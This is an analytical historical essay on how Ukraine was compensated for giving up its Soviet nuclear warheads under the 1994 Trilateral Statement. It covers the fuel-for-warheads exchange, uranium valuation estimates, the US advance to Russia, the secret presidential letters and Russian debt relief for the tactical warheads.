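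The first step agrees well with the American purchase, in which 500 tonnes of HEU yielded 15,200 tonnes of LEU, according to the Arms Control Association. That is also 3.3 tonnes of HEU per 100 tonnes of LEU.

The second step is harder to check. Sixteen kilograms per warhead is close to SIPRI's average of 15, but other sources imply more. An NTI retrospective on the American purchase describes 500 tonnes as enough for 20,000 warheads, or 25 kg each. Scoblic reports in *United States, Russia Approve New "HEU Deal" Contract* that Russia had converted about 150 tonnes from almost 6,000 weapons, which is also about 25 kg each. The two figures are probably not independent. The International Atomic Energy Agency's rule of thumb is that one bomb requires HEU containing 25 kg of uranium-235, and both totals look as if they were calculated from that figure.

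The table shows how the estimate changes with each assumption. All the values use $24 million per tonne of HEU and 1,900 warheads.

| Assumption | HEU per warhead | HEU in 1,900 warheads | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case above | 16 kg | 31 tonnes | $750 million |
| Fuel enriched to 4.0 percent | 14 kg | 27 tonnes | $640 million |
| Fuel enriched to 3.6 percent | 12 kg | 23 tonnes | $540 million |
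| 100 tonnes paid for 300 warheads | 11 kg | 21 tonnes | $500 million |
| 100 tonnes was half the payment for 200 warheads | 33 kg | 62 tonnes | $1.5 billion |
| Costs had already taken a quarter of the LEU | 22 kg | 42 tonnes | $1.0 billion |
| SIPRI's average, ignoring the Annex | 15 kg | 29 tonnes | $680 million |
| 25 kg per warhead, ignoring the Annex | 25 kg | 48 tonnes | $1.1 billion |

The main uncertainty is what the 100 tonnes of fuel compensated Ukraine for. The Annex says Russia will supply this fuel "to begin the process of compensation", which could describe either a first instalment at the full rate or a partial payment. It also requires Ukraine to send "at least" 200 warheads, so Ukraine could send more without Russia owing more fuel by the deadline. Taken literally, the Annex sets two minimum quantities and one date, but no exchange rate between warheads and fuel.

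Russia's deduction for costs is the other big unknown. If the 100 tonnes was left after that deduction, the warheads contained more HEU than the illustrative case implies. At the contract price of $82.10 per SWU, the 4 million SWU needed to dilute 30 tonnes of HEU would cost about $330 million, nearly half the sale price of the resulting LEU. If Russia had charged Ukraine at that rate and still owed 100 tonnes for 200 warheads, each warhead would have held about 30 kg of HEU. That is more than any outside estimate, so Russia probably charged less, if the 100 tonnes was full payment at all.

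For this reason, $750 million is a better estimate of what Ukraine would receive at the Annex's apparent rate than of what it gave up. At 100 tonnes of LEU for every 200 warheads, Ukraine would receive 950 tonnes for 1,900 warheads, worth about $740 million at $780 per kilogram for 4.4 percent material. The amount of HEU in the warheads does not affect this estimate. The estimate excludes the value added by fabricating the fuel assemblies, because Ukraine was to pay for that work through the deduction.

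The remaining assumptions matter less. Using the former negotiators' count of 1,944 warheads raises the illustrative value by only 2 percent. A lower price matters somewhat more. If the HEU was worth only what it saved USEC, Ukraine's 31 tonnes were worth $540 million to $675 million. The estimate is weaker for the bombers' cruise missile warheads, which made up a third of the total. The Annex's 200 warheads came only from SS-19 and SS-24 missiles, and a different design could have held a different amount of uranium.

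### The officials' billion, and a higher Ukrainian figure

When the presidents signed, American officials valued the uranium of "all the nuclear states" at $12 billion after processing, with about $1 billion of that for Ukraine, according to the Deseret News. At the contract price, $1 billion corresponds to 42 tonnes of HEU, or about 22 kg for each of 1,900 warheads.

The $1 billion and $750 million figures may be consistent. A "post-processing" value suggests the price of the finished LEU before subtracting the cost of making it, whereas Ukraine was to be paid after that cost was subtracted. If a quarter of the LEU went to cover costs, $1 billion of uranium would become about $750 million of fuel, and the officials' figure would match the Annex. However, the newspaper also calls the $1 billion "future profits", which would normally mean a sum after costs. Another possibility is that the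 officials used a round 25 kg per warhead and then rounded the result down.

A Ukrainian textbook gives a much higher estimate of $2.8 billion for the uranium and plutonium in the missiles. This is not comparable with the American figure because it includes plutonium, which the negotiators valued at zero. The uranium alone could hardly be worth that much, since at $24 million per tonne, $2.8 billion would buy 117 tonnes of HEU, or over 60 kg for every strategic warhead.

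One possible explanation is that the estimate also covered the tactical warheads. If Ukraine had had 2,500 of these, its total would have been 4,400 warheads, and at 25 kg of HEU per warhead, the uranium in all of them would be worth about $2.6 billion. But the textbook refers to missiles, and it gives the same $2.8 billion for something else just before, so its compiler may have confused two numbers. The Statement and Annex contain no valuation of the uranium that could support the figure. Without a document from the time showing who made the estimate and how, the $2.8 billion is weak evidence that Ukraine was underpaid.

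### Agreeing on a price for a secret quantity

The Americans could buy Russian warhead uranium without knowing how much was in a warhead, because they paid for LEU by weight and enrichment, which they could measure on delivery. They did want proof that it came from weapons, and the agreement required monitoring "from the time that HEU is made available for conversion". Timbie writes that American observers watched Russian workers mill metal from weapons components into chips, burn it to make oxide, turn that into gas and dilute it. The workers had dismantled the warheads before the observers' work began, so the Americans could verify the tonnage without learning anything about a particular design.

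Ukraine's position was harder because it was exchanging warheads for fuel. It could count the warheads and weigh the fuel, but the fair ratio between them depended on how much HEU a warhead held, which only Russia knew. Kyiv also could not derive a reliable figure from the total Soviet stock. Timbie cites outside estimates that the Soviet Union had made between 1,000 and 1,300 tonnes of HEU for weapons, and how much of it had gone into each type of warhead was even less certain.

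Ukrainian monitors did not solve this problem. In February 1994 Russia agreed to let Ukrainian experts observe the dismantling of the strategic warheads, to confirm that it took the weapons apart and would not reuse them. Pifer says the Russian military regarded this as a nearly unprecedented step, but he does not mention any right to weigh the removed components or measure their enrichment. The Russians were also unwilling to discuss dismantling in front of Americans, so they settled these arrangements with the Ukrainians alone. The United States was the only other government at the talks with experience of designing warheads, and it might have been able to tell whether a Russian figure was reasonable.

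The two sides could still make a deal by agreeing on totals. A schedule that exchanges a set number of warheads for a set tonnage of fuel does not reveal what is in any one warhead, especially when it combines two types of missile. The Annex's vague wording, perhaps deliberate, also helped conceal this. If it had stated that 100 tonnes was the full compensation for 200 warheads and had given the enrichment and the deduction, anyone could have calculated the average HEU content per warhead using the arithmetic above.

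Secrecy shifted most of the risk to Ukraine, which had to trust Russia's figures for how much HEU the warheads held, how enriched it was, and what conversion and fabrication cost. Russia had a financial reason to understate the quantity and enrichment and overstate the costs. The American contract gave Ukraine an independent price for LEU, which limited how far Russia could inflate the deduction by undervaluing the fuel, but it didn't help Ukraine check the quantity of uranium. If Kyiv thought Russia's figure for the quantity was too low, its main recourse was to stop sending warheads.

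## How fuel was exchanged for warheads

At a meeting in London in August 1993, Ukrainian diplomats asked for compensation for the uranium in Ukraine's former tactical warheads. Pifer recounts that the Russians would not agree to supply fuel for it. Ukraine had no tactical warheads left to withhold, but it still had strategic ones. Under the Trilateral Statement, it was to receive fuel for the strategic warheads while they were leaving the country.

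### The terms

The Annex to the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* set a ten-month deadline, 14 November 1994, for the first deliveries of at least 200 warheads from Ukraine and 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in fuel assemblies from Russia. Overall, Ukraine would transfer all its warheads "in the shortest possible time", and Russia would supply the fuel it owed for them "within the same time period".

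The Annex gives no deadline for removing the last warhead from Ukraine. Kravchuk gave one, 1 June 1996, in a private letter. Pifer explains that the Ukrainian government did not want to reveal that it would give up the warheads so long before START I's seven-year limit. In May 1994 Valeriy Shmarov, the deputy prime minister who had negotiated the deal, was still saying publicly that the last warhead would leave no later than 1997.

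The opening delivery of 200 warheads in ten months was about a tenth of the arsenal, at a rate of 20 a month. If Ukraine sent only that minimum, it would have to send the other 1,700 in eighteen and a half months, or 92 a month, to meet the secret deadline. Each government could therefore see whether the other kept its word before most of the warheads moved. This first stage also began immediately, whereas the two years that the failed Massandra deal allowed for the whole transfer would have started only when the Rada ratified START I.

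Ukraine also had to remove the warheads from all 46 of its SS-24 missiles within the ten months. That came to 460 warheads, but only 200 had to leave the country, so Ukraine could keep the rest in its own bunkers until Russia compensated it for them. By September 1994 it had removed the warheads from 37 SS-24s and 40 SS-19s, according to *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994*. Those missiles had carried 610 warheads, about half of which Ukraine had sent to Russia. This arrangement took missiles that could reach the United States out of service early while letting Ukraine keep most of its bargaining power.

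### Why neither side would go first

If Ukraine had sent all the warheads first, it could not have made Russia deliver the fuel, because no court would have enforced the bargain and Ukraine could not have taken the warheads back from Russian storage. Russia worried that if it delivered all the fuel first, Ukraine might burn it and keep the weapons. This fear was reasonable, because Ukraine's parliament had voted in November 1993 to destroy only 42 percent of the warheads.

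Splitting a trade into instalments limits what either side can lose. Suppose a seller has 100 crates of goods, a buyer has promised $10 for each, and neither can sue the other. If either side delivers everything first, it can lose $1,000. If they instead make ten exchanges, with ten crates and $100 sent on the same day each time, a side that is cheated loses $100 and stops trading. In general, if goods worth *V* change hands in *n* equal instalments, the most either side can lose is *V*/*n*.

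Instalments also give both sides a reason to be honest, at least early on. Suppose each crate costs $10 and is worth $15 to the buyer, so that he gains $50 from every honest exchange of ten. If he takes the first ten crates without paying, he saves $100 but loses the nine exchanges still to come, which are worth $450 to him. With only one exchange still to come, he would save $100 and lose only $50. A seller who foresees this may refuse to ship the ninth instalment, which gives the buyer less reason to pay for the eighth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier instalment. Game theorists call this backward induction, and taken literally it rules out the trade altogether. In practice people do make such trades, usually because they have something else to lose by cheating.

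Russia also had a lot to lose by cheating, above all its $12 billion uranium sale to the United States, which Washington had already delayed over Ukraine's compensation. Ukraine was counting on American aid and Russian gas. The last few warheads mattered to Moscow and Washington almost as much as the first thousand, because Ukraine would not be free of nuclear weapons until they were gone. Ukraine's leverage therefore shrank more slowly than its stock of warheads, which made it riskier for Russia to cheat near the end.

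In 1994 each full train from Ukraine carried 60 warheads. At the Annex's apparent rate of 100 tonnes of LEU for 200 warheads, Russia owed 30 tonnes for each train, worth about $23 million at the American contract price. That is 3 percent of the value of the whole exchange. If Russia delivered fuel as fast as Ukraine shipped warheads, Ukraine would never have much more than this at risk.

Kazakhstan handled the exchange less well than Ukraine, because it promised to deliver its warheads before it knew what it would receive for them. It had sent 12 missiles to Russia by February 1994 and then stopped, because the two governments disagreed about compensation for the uranium in the warheads. In March its president agreed with Yeltsin to transfer all the warheads within 14 months. In late November, with half of that time gone, Kazakhstan's foreign minister said the compensation talks were still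 going on.

### The $60 million advance

Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, which Pifer describes as financially stretched, had to start spending almost immediately to make fuel assemblies and ship them to Ukraine. Dismantling also cost $100,000 per weapon, a ministry official said in April 1994, which would be $20 million for the first 200 warheads. The ministry expected large revenues from selling uranium to the United States, but only later. *HEU Agreement* dates the first arrival of LEU from Russian weapons in the United States to June 1995, seven months after the deadline for Ukraine's first 100 tonnes.

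The United States paid Russia a $60 million advance before receiving any uranium. It would deduct the advance from what it later owed under the contract, so Russia would repay the money in uranium.

The $60 million advance was a loan, not a grant, and its cost to the United States was small compared with the amount paid out. At the contract price, LEU from the first 10 tonnes of Russian HEU would earn Russia about $150 million in prompt payments for enrichment work. The advance would be deducted from this, leaving $90 million to be paid on delivery. Russia therefore gained only the use of $60 million for a year or so, which would be worth about $3 million at 5 percent a year. The Annex does not mention interest. The United States also took the risk that Russia would never deliver the uranium.

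The table traces the payments, leaving out the debt relief and the American aid for dismantling.

| From | To | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Russia | About 1,900 strategic warheads | March 1994 to June 1996 |
| Russia | Ukraine | Fuel assemblies | From April 1994 |
| United States | Russia | $60 million in advance | By August 1994 |
| Russia | USEC, the American buyer | LEU from dismantled weapons | From June 1995 |
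| USEC | Russia | The price of that LEU, less the advance | From June 1995 |
| American electricity companies | USEC | The price of enrichment work | As USEC delivered fuel to them |

Russia ultimately bore the cost of compensating Ukraine. The American side advanced cash when Russia needed it, but Russia gave Ukraine the fuel and repaid the advance with more uranium. Timbie's description of the compensation as "financed by the HEU Agreement" is therefore accurate only for the cash.

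Timbie also gives a larger figure for the advance, $160 million in all, but only $60 million appears in the Annex. The other $100 million may be a payment described by the GAO (1999), the audit agency of the US Congress. It reports that in October 1996 Russian officials agreed to stronger monitoring of their blending plants in return for a $100 million advance, also credited against later deliveries of LEU. However, the GAO gives a different purpose for the money than Timbie does, and the last warhead had left Ukraine four months earlier. Either the later advance served two purposes, or Timbie, writing a decade afterwards, combined two transactions.

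The uranium in Ukraine's first fuel assemblies almost certainly did not come from its own warheads. The fuel arrived in April 1994, about a month after the first warheads reached Russia, which was too little time to dismantle them, convert and dilute the metal, and make fuel from it. The Annex does not require the LEU to come from any particular source. This helped make the exchange simultaneous, since otherwise Ukraine would have had to wait for the whole process before receiving anything. It also let Russia do what it liked with the uranium from Ukraine's warheads, including sell it. In February 1994 there were reports that USEC would buy 50 more tonnes of HEU from those warheads, though the total in Timbie's account of the sale is still 500 tonnes.

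### Why fuel and not cash

Cash may have been less useful to Ukraine than fuel of the same price. Even if the Russian government had found the money, it might have subtracted it from Ukraine's gas debt instead of paying it. It could also have charged Ukraine for the fuel, but that would have openly broken the Annex.

Fuel was also easier to defend in Kyiv, because members of parliament could check a delivery of fuel assemblies without having to trust a valuation of secret material. In the *Letter of President L. Kravchuk to Speaker of the Verkhovna Rada* (1994), dated 24 January, Kravchuk wrote that the warheads would leave with "simultaneous compensation in the form of supplies" for nuclear power. He argued that the Statement and Annex met the requirements of the Rada's November resolution, and he asked the Rada to drop its reservations.

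The arrangement suited Russia because its own workers could make the fuel from its own uranium, in an industry with spare capacity. It also kept Ukraine's reactors running on Russian fuel, which Ukraine would presumably have to buy once the free deliveries ended. The United States could achieve its aims without asking Congress for money to buy the warheads. It could also expect the uranium to end up in civilian reactors under international inspection, whereas a government could spend cash on anything, including maintaining missiles.

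In return for these advantages, Ukraine gave up any choice over how to use its compensation. Fuel assemblies fit only the reactors they are made for, and Ukraine could not use them to pay pensions or gas bills. This drawback became clear in March 1994, when the Russian gas company Gazprom announced that it would cut supplies to Ukraine by three quarters until Ukraine paid. Nuclear fuel could not replace the gas in gas-fired factories. Kravchuk warned that factories might stop and that Ukraine could then fulfil none of its agreements, including the nuclear ones.

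The arrangement also prolonged Ukraine's dependence on Russia for fuel. A single plant in Novosibirsk, Siberia, made all the Russian fuel for Ukraine's water-cooled reactors. The Ukrainian government tried to use the compensation to end this dependence. From 1993 it issued directives on building its own fuel industry, and a special fund was to collect part of the income from electricity generated with the fuel from the exchange. According to NTI, the fund was meant to receive about $800 million but got only a fraction of it, and devaluation had wiped out much of the value of what the power stations still owed. Gudyma, a Ukrainian critic of the programme, also blamed a strong pro-Russian lobby in almost every government. Compensation in cash would not necessarily have worked better, because a government that could not collect money from its own power stations might well have spent the cash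 on something more urgent than a fuel industry.

### Inspections for the fuel

Russia needed Ukraine to accept safeguards before it could export the fuel freely. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that a country is not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 1992 the main exporting countries, including Russia, had agreed to supply a non-nuclear state only if safeguards covered all its nuclear activities. In January 1994 Ukraine had no agreement with the IAEA for such safeguards. In the Annex, Russia and the United States agreed to promote one, which would "allow the unimpeded export of fuel assemblies".

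The IAEA's standard agreement is for non-nuclear members of the NPT, which Ukraine had not yet joined, so Ukraine made a separate agreement with the agency. Nicolai Steinberg, Ukraine's chief nuclear regulator, and Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, signed it in Vienna on 28 September 1994. The first fuel from Russia had arrived almost six months earlier.

After joining the NPT, Ukraine signed the standard safeguards agreement on 21 September 1995. It came into force on 22 January 1998, according to the IAEA's *Соглашение между Украиной и Международным агентством по атомной энергии о применении гарантий* (1998). The earlier agreement mattered more politically because Ukraine accepted inspections of all its nuclear activities seven weeks before the Rada voted to join the NPT, in order to receive its compensation on a regular basis.

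### The right to watch the dismantling

Kyiv also wanted to be sure that Russia would destroy the warheads and not add them to its own arsenal. In a May 1992 letter to President Bush, Kravchuk asked for international monitoring to confirm that nobody reused the nuclear charges. The Annex instead provided for Ukrainian representatives, not an international body, to monitor the dismantling of "these warheads", which in context means the first 200 or so. The agreement of February 1994 extended Ukraine's right to monitor to the strategic warheads generally.

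Without observers, Ukraine would have had only Russia's word that its strategic warheads were being dismantled, not stored. Russia told the Americans that it was dismantling 2,000 to 3,000 warheads a year, but it had many thousands waiting. In June 1994, two years after the last tactical warheads left Ukraine, a Russian Defence Ministry spokesman said that Russia had dismantled half of those it had collected from the other republics. The rest were presumably intact in storage.

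The payments did not formally depend on the observers' findings. Russia owed fuel when Ukraine transferred a warhead, whether or not it had been dismantled. If the observers had found that Russia was keeping warheads, Ukraine could have stopped the next train, but only until June 1996. After that it had no more warheads to withhold, even if some were still waiting to be dismantled in Russia. The arrangement still seems to have reassured Ukraine somewhat. In March 1994 Ashton Carter, a US assistant secretary of defence, said he was optimistic about disarmament in Ukraine because the Ukrainians appeared to believe that Russia would dismantle the weapons.

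### Deliveries in 1994

The Annex did not set a detailed timetable. American officials expected to spend months brokering one, but the Russians and Ukrainians met without them in early February and agreed on monthly schedules for warheads and fuel. The Independent's *Draft deal on Ukraine nuclear arms* (1994) described the agreement on compensation as preliminary, but an adviser to Kravchuk announced on 10 February that the two sides had worked out the details.

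For each shipment, crews removed the warheads from the missiles, convoys drove them to a railway, and trains took them to a dismantling plant in Russia. The first 60 warheads arrived by 6 March. The United States supplied the convoys from the Pervomaysk missile base with petrol, diesel, tyres, jeeps and batteries.

The second train was due to leave on 9 March. The next day Ukraine's Defence Ministry announced a delay, because the Russian press had published the time and place of departure. On 11 March Ukraine suspended the transfers altogether, saying it had to clarify the schedule and routes. The leak justified caution, but it was probably not the only reason for the suspension. Kravchuk had said on television on 5 March that further shipments were uncertain as long as Ukraine had a fuel crisis, and the suspension came within a week of his warning about Gazprom's cuts.

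The second 60 warheads reached Russia later in March, which gave Ukraine stronger grounds for complaint. On 21 March the defence minister, Vitaliy Radetsky, pointed out that Ukraine had sent 120 warheads and received no fuel. He said that Ukraine would reconsider its timetable if Russia did not deliver. At the Annex's apparent rate, Russia by then owed Ukraine 60 tonnes of LEU, worth about $47 million. The exchange was not yet simultaneous, so Ukraine bore the risk of going uncompensated.

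The next day, the head of Ukraine's Atomic Energy Committee, Mikhail Umanets, explained the delay, saying that Russia would supply the fuel once the United States had paid it the $60 million. On 5 April Ukraine announced that Russian fuel had arrived and that it would send another 60 warheads, which left around the beginning of May. Ukraine had stopped after two trains and started again when it received fuel, which was roughly how the instalments were supposed to work.

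Accounts differ on where the first fuel delivery went. The Moscow Times' *Russia Fuels Chernobyl* quotes a Russian nuclear ministry official as saying that a train with 120 fuel assemblies was on its way to Chornobyl. In mid-April, a Russian Foreign Ministry spokesman referred to a delivery to the Zaporizhzhia power station. The destination greatly affects the amount of uranium involved. An assembly for a Zaporizhzhia-type reactor holds a little over 400 kg of uranium, so 120 would contain about 50 tonnes, half of what Russia owed by November. Chornobyl's assemblies are much smaller, and 120 would contain only about 13 tonnes.

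The American advance to Moscow did not end the money problems. On 7 April the deputy director of the Novosibirsk plant, which made the fuel, warned that shipments might be interrupted because the Russian state was not meeting its commitments to the plant on time.

The Rada was another source of uncertainty. On 28 June it voted to debate suspending the shipments because of the dispute with Russia over Crimea, but it set no date. Leonid Kuchma, who won the presidency in July, had not favoured the Trilateral Statement, yet he said Ukraine had to fulfil it and that he saw "no other way out". The trains continued to run. The table gives the running totals from the *Chronology*.

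| Date in 1994 | Warheads sent so far | Fuel received so far |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 60 | None |
| 21 March | 120 | None |
| 5 April | 120 | First delivery |
| Early May | 180 | |
| Late June | 240 | |
| 3 August | 300 | Two shipments |
| 4 October | 360 | |
| 16 November | About 400 | |
| 15 December | | 102 tonnes |

Ukraine passed its minimum of 200 warheads by the end of June and had sent twice that number by the mid-November deadline. Russia only just met its own minimum of 100 tonnes of fuel, and may have met it late. The Russian atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, gave the figure of 102 tonnes a month after the deadline.

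At 100 tonnes of fuel for every 200 warheads, Ukraine should have received 200 tonnes for its 400 warheads. The monthly schedules agreed in February probably did not follow the Annex's apparent rate. If they had, Russia would have been behind with half the fuel, worth about $76 million, yet Pifer, whose government received regular reports from both sides, writes of minor delays and complaints and no major hitches. The schedules may have provided for less fuel per warhead overall, or for warheads to move faster than fuel at first and for fuel to catch up later. In either case, Ukraine delivered warheads in 1994 ahead of the published terms.

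### The last trains

Warhead transfers sped up after 1994. Carter told Congress in October 1994 that Ukraine still had 880 missile warheads and 494 for cruise missiles. This implies an original total of about 1,730, some 170 fewer than the usual figure, because estimates of the bombers' weapons varied. Ukraine therefore sent between 1,300 and 1,500 warheads in the eighteen and a half months after mid-November 1994, or 70 to 80 a month, compared with fewer than 50 a month before. The split between 1995 and 1996 is less clear. American officials counted 1,097 warheads transferred from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus by mid-March 1995. At least 45 of those were Belarusian, so Ukraine's share was at most about 1,050.

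The total amount of fuel is even more uncertain. Pifer writes that Russia made regular shipments in return for the warheads but gives no tonnage. If Russia eventually delivered fuel at the Annex's apparent rate, Ukraine received about 950 tonnes of LEU for 1,900 warheads. If the late 1994 ratio continued to the end, it received only about 480. The *Chronology* stops in December 1994, when the latest figure was Mikhailov's 102 tonnes.

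Ukraine almost missed the secret deadline of 1 June 1996 set in Kravchuk's letter. Officials had warned that it might not have the money to finish on time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Transfers Its Last Nuclear Warhead to Russia*, and in May a dispute over debt relief nearly stopped the final shipments. The last two trains left on 31 May, and a 2014 Brookings Institution retrospective dates their arrival in Russia to 1 June.

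## Debt relief for the tactical warheads and American aid for dismantling

Ukraine received fuel assemblies as payment for its strategic warheads while it was handing them over. In January 1994 it also wanted compensation for the uranium in the tactical warheads it had sent to Russia in 1992, for which it had received nothing. It wanted money, too, to destroy the missiles, silos and bombers that would remain after the strategic warheads were gone. Russia cancelled energy debt to compensate Ukraine for the tactical warheads, and the United States paid towards the destruction.

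Debt relief and American aid both differed from the reactor fuel as compensation. The debt relief was for tactical warheads that Ukraine could no longer withhold until Russia paid. The American aid only covered dismantling expenses that the agreement itself created. If Ukraine spent $10 million destroying silos and the United States refunded all of it, Ukraine would be no richer, whereas it could use $10 million of reactor fuel.

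### A claim for warheads already gone

Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, seems not to have known when the last tactical warheads left. He and Yeltsin had signed an agreement on removal procedures on 18 April 1992, according to Russia in Global Affairs. In Washington in early May, a reporter asked Kravchuk about a claim from Moscow that all the tactical warheads had gone, and he replied that about half had. The next day he said that all had gone except those of the Black Sea Fleet. Pifer thinks that either the defence ministry had not kept Kravchuk informed or the Russians had not kept the Ukrainians informed. The episode caused some resentment in Kyiv.

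Some Ukrainians had tried to stop the removal. Skipalskiy, a former head of Ukrainian military intelligence, told RFE/RL that civilian officials in the Ivano-Frankivsk region, which had a large storage base, began calling it a mistake. Former negotiators who met in 2008 recalled that the withdrawal was generally professional but agreed that it left the question of payment unresolved.

By early 1993 Russia considered the question of compensation for the tactical warheads closed. On 3 March Ukraine's Foreign Ministry suggested points to raise with the Russian prime minister in a note, *On a comprehensive solution for a wide range of issues* (1993). According to the note, Russia was ready to discuss compensation for the strategic warheads if Ukraine accepted that Russia owned them, but refused to discuss the tactical ones. The ministry added that Russia had set the same condition for supplying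 safety components for the warheads.

Russia could argue for refusing compensation on the grounds that Ukraine had only done what it promised. In December 1991 Ukraine had agreed with the other members of the Commonwealth of Independent States that the tactical weapons would be dismantled by 1 July 1992, and it had not named a price. The ministry answered that Ukraine had never renounced ownership of the warheads' components in any document. This is reasonable, since agreeing to have weapons dismantled does not necessarily mean giving away the material left over.

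The ministry wanted payment for all the warheads that had been in Ukraine "at the time of independence", which included both tactical and strategic ones. By January 1994 only the strategic warheads remained, so the Trilateral Statement's promise to pay for uranium in warheads "located on their territories" would naturally exclude the tactical ones.

Kravchuk could not easily drop the claim, because the Rada had made compensation for the tactical warheads one of its conditions when it ratified START I in November 1993. He could also press the claim by refusing to send Russia the strategic warheads until it paid for the tactical ones it had already received.

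### Talbott's suggestion

The claim came up in London in August 1993, at the first joint meeting of American, Russian and Ukrainian diplomats. The Russians refused to supply fuel in compensation for the tactical warheads. Ukraine owed Russia between $1.5 billion and $2 billion for gas and could not pay. The American representative, Strobe Talbott, therefore suggested to Georgiy Mamedov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, that Russia satisfy the Ukrainians by cancelling part of the debt, since it had little prospect of collecting the money.

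American officials had proposed debt relief for the strategic warheads a few months earlier, but the Russians had preferred to supply fuel. For the tactical warheads, the Russians agreed to debt relief. Pifer does not say why, but money may have been one reason, since fuel would have cost Russia's atomic energy ministry funds it did not have, while cancelling a debt required no spending. Debt relief may also have been easier to hide, because Moscow and Kyiv argued constantly about gas bills and a reduction in one might attract little notice.

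By January 1994 Mamedov was willing to cancel debt, but said that Russia could not admit publicly what the relief was for. Moscow worried that other republics would want the same. Washington had a similar concern in 1992, when James Baker hesitated to give Ukraine security assurances because he thought that other republics would want them too. He relented once his officials showed that the assurances could repeat commitments the United States had already made. Russia could not present the debt relief as a repeat of earlier commitments, because it had not paid any republic for tactical warheads before.

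### The private letters

The negotiators in Washington settled most of the Trilateral Statement on 3 and 4 January 1994, but two points were still unresolved when Mamedov left for New York. Russia wanted a definite date for the last warhead to leave Ukraine. Valeriy Shmarov, who led the Ukrainian delegation, was willing to promise 1 June 1996 but would not make the date public. Ukraine wanted a promise of payment for the tactical warheads, which Russia was willing to give but would not make public either.

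American officials then proposed that the presidents exchange private letters:

- Kravchuk would promise that all the warheads would leave Ukraine by 1 June 1996.
- Yeltsin would promise compensation for the uranium in the tactical warheads, with the exact amount to be agreed within four months.
- Clinton would confirm that he had received letters making these promises.

Shmarov accepted the plan at a hastily arranged meeting in the Ukrainian embassy. Talbott reached Mamedov by telephone in New York, and Mamedov tentatively agreed.

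The presidents exchanged the letters in the Kremlin on 14 January, at a twenty-minute meeting just before the signing ceremony. According to an American note-taker's record, *Trilateral Meeting with President Boris Yeltsin of Russia on Security Issues* (White House, 1994), Yeltsin told the others that the letters were "part of the package". When Clinton suggested going next door to sign the agreements, Yeltsin said that they had to exchange the letters first.

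According to the record, Yeltsin gave Ukraine 28½ months from 14 January, which runs to the end of May 1996 and fits the deadline of 1 June. Pifer evidently made a slip in giving the period as 24½ months, which would have ended in January 1996.

Kravchuk and Yeltsin each promised something the other badly wanted, but neither could have done so openly without serious trouble. Secrecy hid Kravchuk's early deadline from critics who believed he gave too much away, and it hid Yeltsin's promise from the other republics.

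Kravchuk's promise was firmer than Yeltsin's, because Kravchuk committed to a date while Yeltsin only agreed to negotiate an amount. Yeltsin told the Kremlin meeting that the compensation had to correspond with the Massandra accords, which had collapsed the previous autumn, and that Russia's costs for storing and transporting the weapons would be taken into account. If he meant that Russia would subtract those costs from its payment, Ukraine could have received considerably less.

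Both promises were also hard to enforce in public. If Russia had cancelled nothing, Kravchuk could hardly have complained to the Rada without revealing what he had offered in return. Clinton's letter helped a little because it gave a third government a record of what the other two had promised, but it did not oblige the United States to act if either broke its promise.

The secrecy put Kravchuk at a disadvantage almost at once. When he asked the Rada on 24 January to drop its reservations, he listed the security guarantees, the fuel and the American money. He did not mention Yeltsin's promise to pay for the tactical warheads, although the Rada had demanded such payment, or the June 1996 deadline. The Rada agreed to ratify START I without conditions on 3 February, by 260 votes to 3. Deputies who relied on the public documents would not have known how soon the warheads would be gone, or that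 Russia had agreed to pay for the tactical ones. The letters' existence eventually became known, and some writers called them secret protocols.

### The write-off

Russia and Ukraine agreed on the size of the write-off in early February 1994, about three months before Yeltsin's deadline. Pifer puts it "in the range of $400-520 million". That was between a fifth and a third of what Ukraine owed for gas. The National Security Archive describes the relief as hundreds of millions of dollars, for oil and gas that Russia had already supplied. The journalist Fred Kaplan (2024) writes in *The Truth About Ukraine’s Decision to Give Up Its Nukes* that Yeltsin forgave "mountains of debt", which is too strong because Ukraine still owed most of its gas debt.

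The debt relief per tactical warhead was low compared with the compensation for each strategic one. If Ukraine gave up 2,500 tactical warheads, Russia cancelled between $160,000 and $210,000 of debt for each. Under the illustrative calculation for the strategic warheads, each contained uranium worth nearly $400,000. The whole write-off would pay for 17 to 22 tonnes of HEU at the American contract price of $24 million per tonne. That is 7 to 9 kg per tactical warhead, compared with 16 kg per strategic one.

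Several things could account for the difference. Tactical warheads come in many designs, and some may have held much less uranium. Russia may have deducted its costs, as Yeltsin had hinted. Or the two sides may have bargained over the amount as they would over any other debt, without calculating it from the uranium. It is difficult to say more because the number of warheads is uncertain. At the highest estimate, 4,200 warheads, the write-off falls to about $110,000 each.

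In May 1996 a disagreement over the debt relief nearly stopped the last warhead shipments. Pifer reports that Kyiv and Moscow resolved it, but doesn't say what it was about. Russia may not have cancelled the debt it had promised to cancel, or the two governments may have disagreed about the final figure within the range of $400 million to $520 million. The timing makes sense, because Ukraine would soon have no warheads left to withhold. It had been unable to secure payment for the tactical warheads by withholding them, so it used the last strategic warheads as leverage.

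### Was the debt worth anything?

Talbott's argument for the write-off can also be used to criticize it. If Russia was never going to collect the money, it gave up nothing by cancelling the debt, and Ukraine was only excused from a debt it would not have paid. On this view, Ukraine received nothing of value for its tactical warheads.

Some simple arithmetic makes the objection more precise. Suppose a debtor owes *D* and can pay at most *R*, so that the creditor will eventually receive whichever is smaller. If the creditor cancels an amount *W*, the cost to him depends on how *R* compares with what is left:

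- If *R* is less than *D* − *W*, the write-off costs him nothing, because the debtor still owes more than he can pay.
- If *R* is between *D* − *W* and *D*, the write-off costs him *R* − (*D* − *W*).
- If *R* is at least *D*, the write-off costs him the full *W*.

Suppose Ukraine owed $2 billion and Russia cancelled $500 million, leaving $1.5 billion. If Ukraine could have paid only $1 billion, Russia would have received that amount with or without the write-off. If Ukraine could have paid $1.8 billion, the write-off would have cost Russia $300 million. Given the state of Ukraine's economy in early 1994, anyone who counted only cash would probably have put *R*, the amount Ukraine could pay, well below $1.5 billion and concluded that the write-off cost Russia nothing.

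But Russia could collect the debt in assets other than cash, as it tried to do with the Black Sea Fleet at Massandra and later did with missiles and bombers. Gazprom could also cut off gas until Ukraine paid something. The debt therefore had value to Russia even if Ukraine had no dollars, and by cancelling part of it, Russia gave up some bargaining power.

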